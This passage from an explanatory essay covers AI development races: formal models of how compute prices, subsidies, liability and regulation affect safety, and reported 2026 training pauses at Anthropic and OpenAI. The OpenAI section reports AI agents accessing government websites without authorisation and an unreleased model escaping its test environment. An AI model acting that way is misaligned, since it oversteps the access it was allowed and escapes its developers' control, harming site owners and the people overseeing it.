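A and B are constants, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A disaster takes the prize from every developer and can impose a further loss on each. With α and β both 0.5, suppose that a fall in price leads a developer to use four times as much computing power for each purpose. Its performance doubles, and its odds of being safe change by a factor of 2/2^θ. If the odds were 4 to 1, the probability of being safe changes from 80% to:

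| θ | Probability of being safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 67% |

In general, when developers are alike, more expensive computing power makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Otherwise, developers cut safety so much that this adds more risk than their lower performance removes.

Subsidising one developer can also reduce safety. A small subsidy may intensify the race, while a very large one lets the recipient win easily and spend the rest on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that a subsidy usually helps when the recipient is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often makes the outcome less safe when the recipient is only slightly more safety-conscious.

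Faster safety research has a more favourable effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where it widens the range of risks at which firms pace themselves. But racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

Both companies accepted delays for safety in the autumn of 2026. In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed the pretraining (initial training) of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

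The delay probably does much less to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a median postponement of two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

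Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation.

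Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one Anthropic adopted alone. The argument about competition predicts this difference, since a company can accept more delay when its rivals must accept it too.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic gave up much commercially by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Parekh's *AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't treat the news as a serious loss, although one morning's trading can't isolate their view of the delay.

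OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused training during the summer, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment.

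These decisions contradict the strongest version of the argument, that no competitor will ever accept a delay for safety. They are consistent with a weaker version, that developers accept only small delays or act only when the danger threatens them directly. An agent that breaks into a government website can cause its developer legal trouble and loss of trust, so OpenAI had self-interested reasons to stop. The delays lasted days or weeks, whereas the common rule in Gan's model would add 51 months.

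Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI's pauses, and participants in the race experiment also tended to make safe choices after others did. But both companies were watching AI advance quickly, which could explain both decisions even if neither company influenced the other.

### How customers, liability and regulation can make safety pay

Customers can reward safety if they can see it. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both safe and capable. In their model, θ is low or even negative in such cases, and developers face little or no trade-off.

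Customers can also punish unsafe developers after the fact. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that share a market in proportion to their speed, where a team that cuts corners on safety loses all its income if customers find out. If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, it takes 60% of the market instead of 50%. With a probability f of exposure, its expected share is 0.6 × (1 − f), so cutting corners is less profitable than being careful once f exceeds one sixth. If being careful also costs a tenth of the market's value, f has to exceed one third. This calculation leaves out any separate prize for finishing first, which would raise the required probability further.

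Employees may have a similar influence. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice once a few candidates gave them this reason. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it also works through customers and the media. His account is first-hand, but he has an interest in the conclusion and gives no figures. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he also acknowledged that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

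Some evidence suggests that safety practices spread. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risk, and publishing one costs far less than delaying a model.

Liability works by making developers pay for harm to others. In the example with a prize of 1, suppose that a developer whose system causes a disaster must pay damages of D. Its expected gain becomes

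p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 + D)p/90),

and the equilibrium risk falls from 1/3 to 1/(3(1 + D)). Damages equal to the prize halve the risk to one sixth. If a breakthrough then halves the risk per point of performance, the developers double their performance and the risk stays at one sixth. So in this example, liability reduces the risk that developers are willing to take, while cheaper safety only lets them reach that risk at a higher performance. Fudenberg and Koh likewise note that firms which bear some of society's losses would find it easier to pace themselves. The weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it owns, and a large enough disaster could leave nobody to sue it.

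Regulation can make restraint benefit each developer by applying it to everyone. A rule that limited both developers to a performance of 15 would raise each one's expected gain from 0.33 to 0.42. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that this gives companies a selfish reason to call for regulation of their own industry. A rule could also cap risk directly. If the cap were one sixth, a developer that halved its risk per point of performance could legally double its performance, which would make safety research a way to compete.

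Safety rules that don't limit speed may achieve much less than rules that do. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. In the model, requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while a common rule on capability research lowers it to 4%. If only one lab follows the capability rule, its rivals slow down only partly.

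A national rule has the same problem with foreign developers. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown as long as the one in Gan's model would have to include China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei also supports coordination with China, but he thinks a complete pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.
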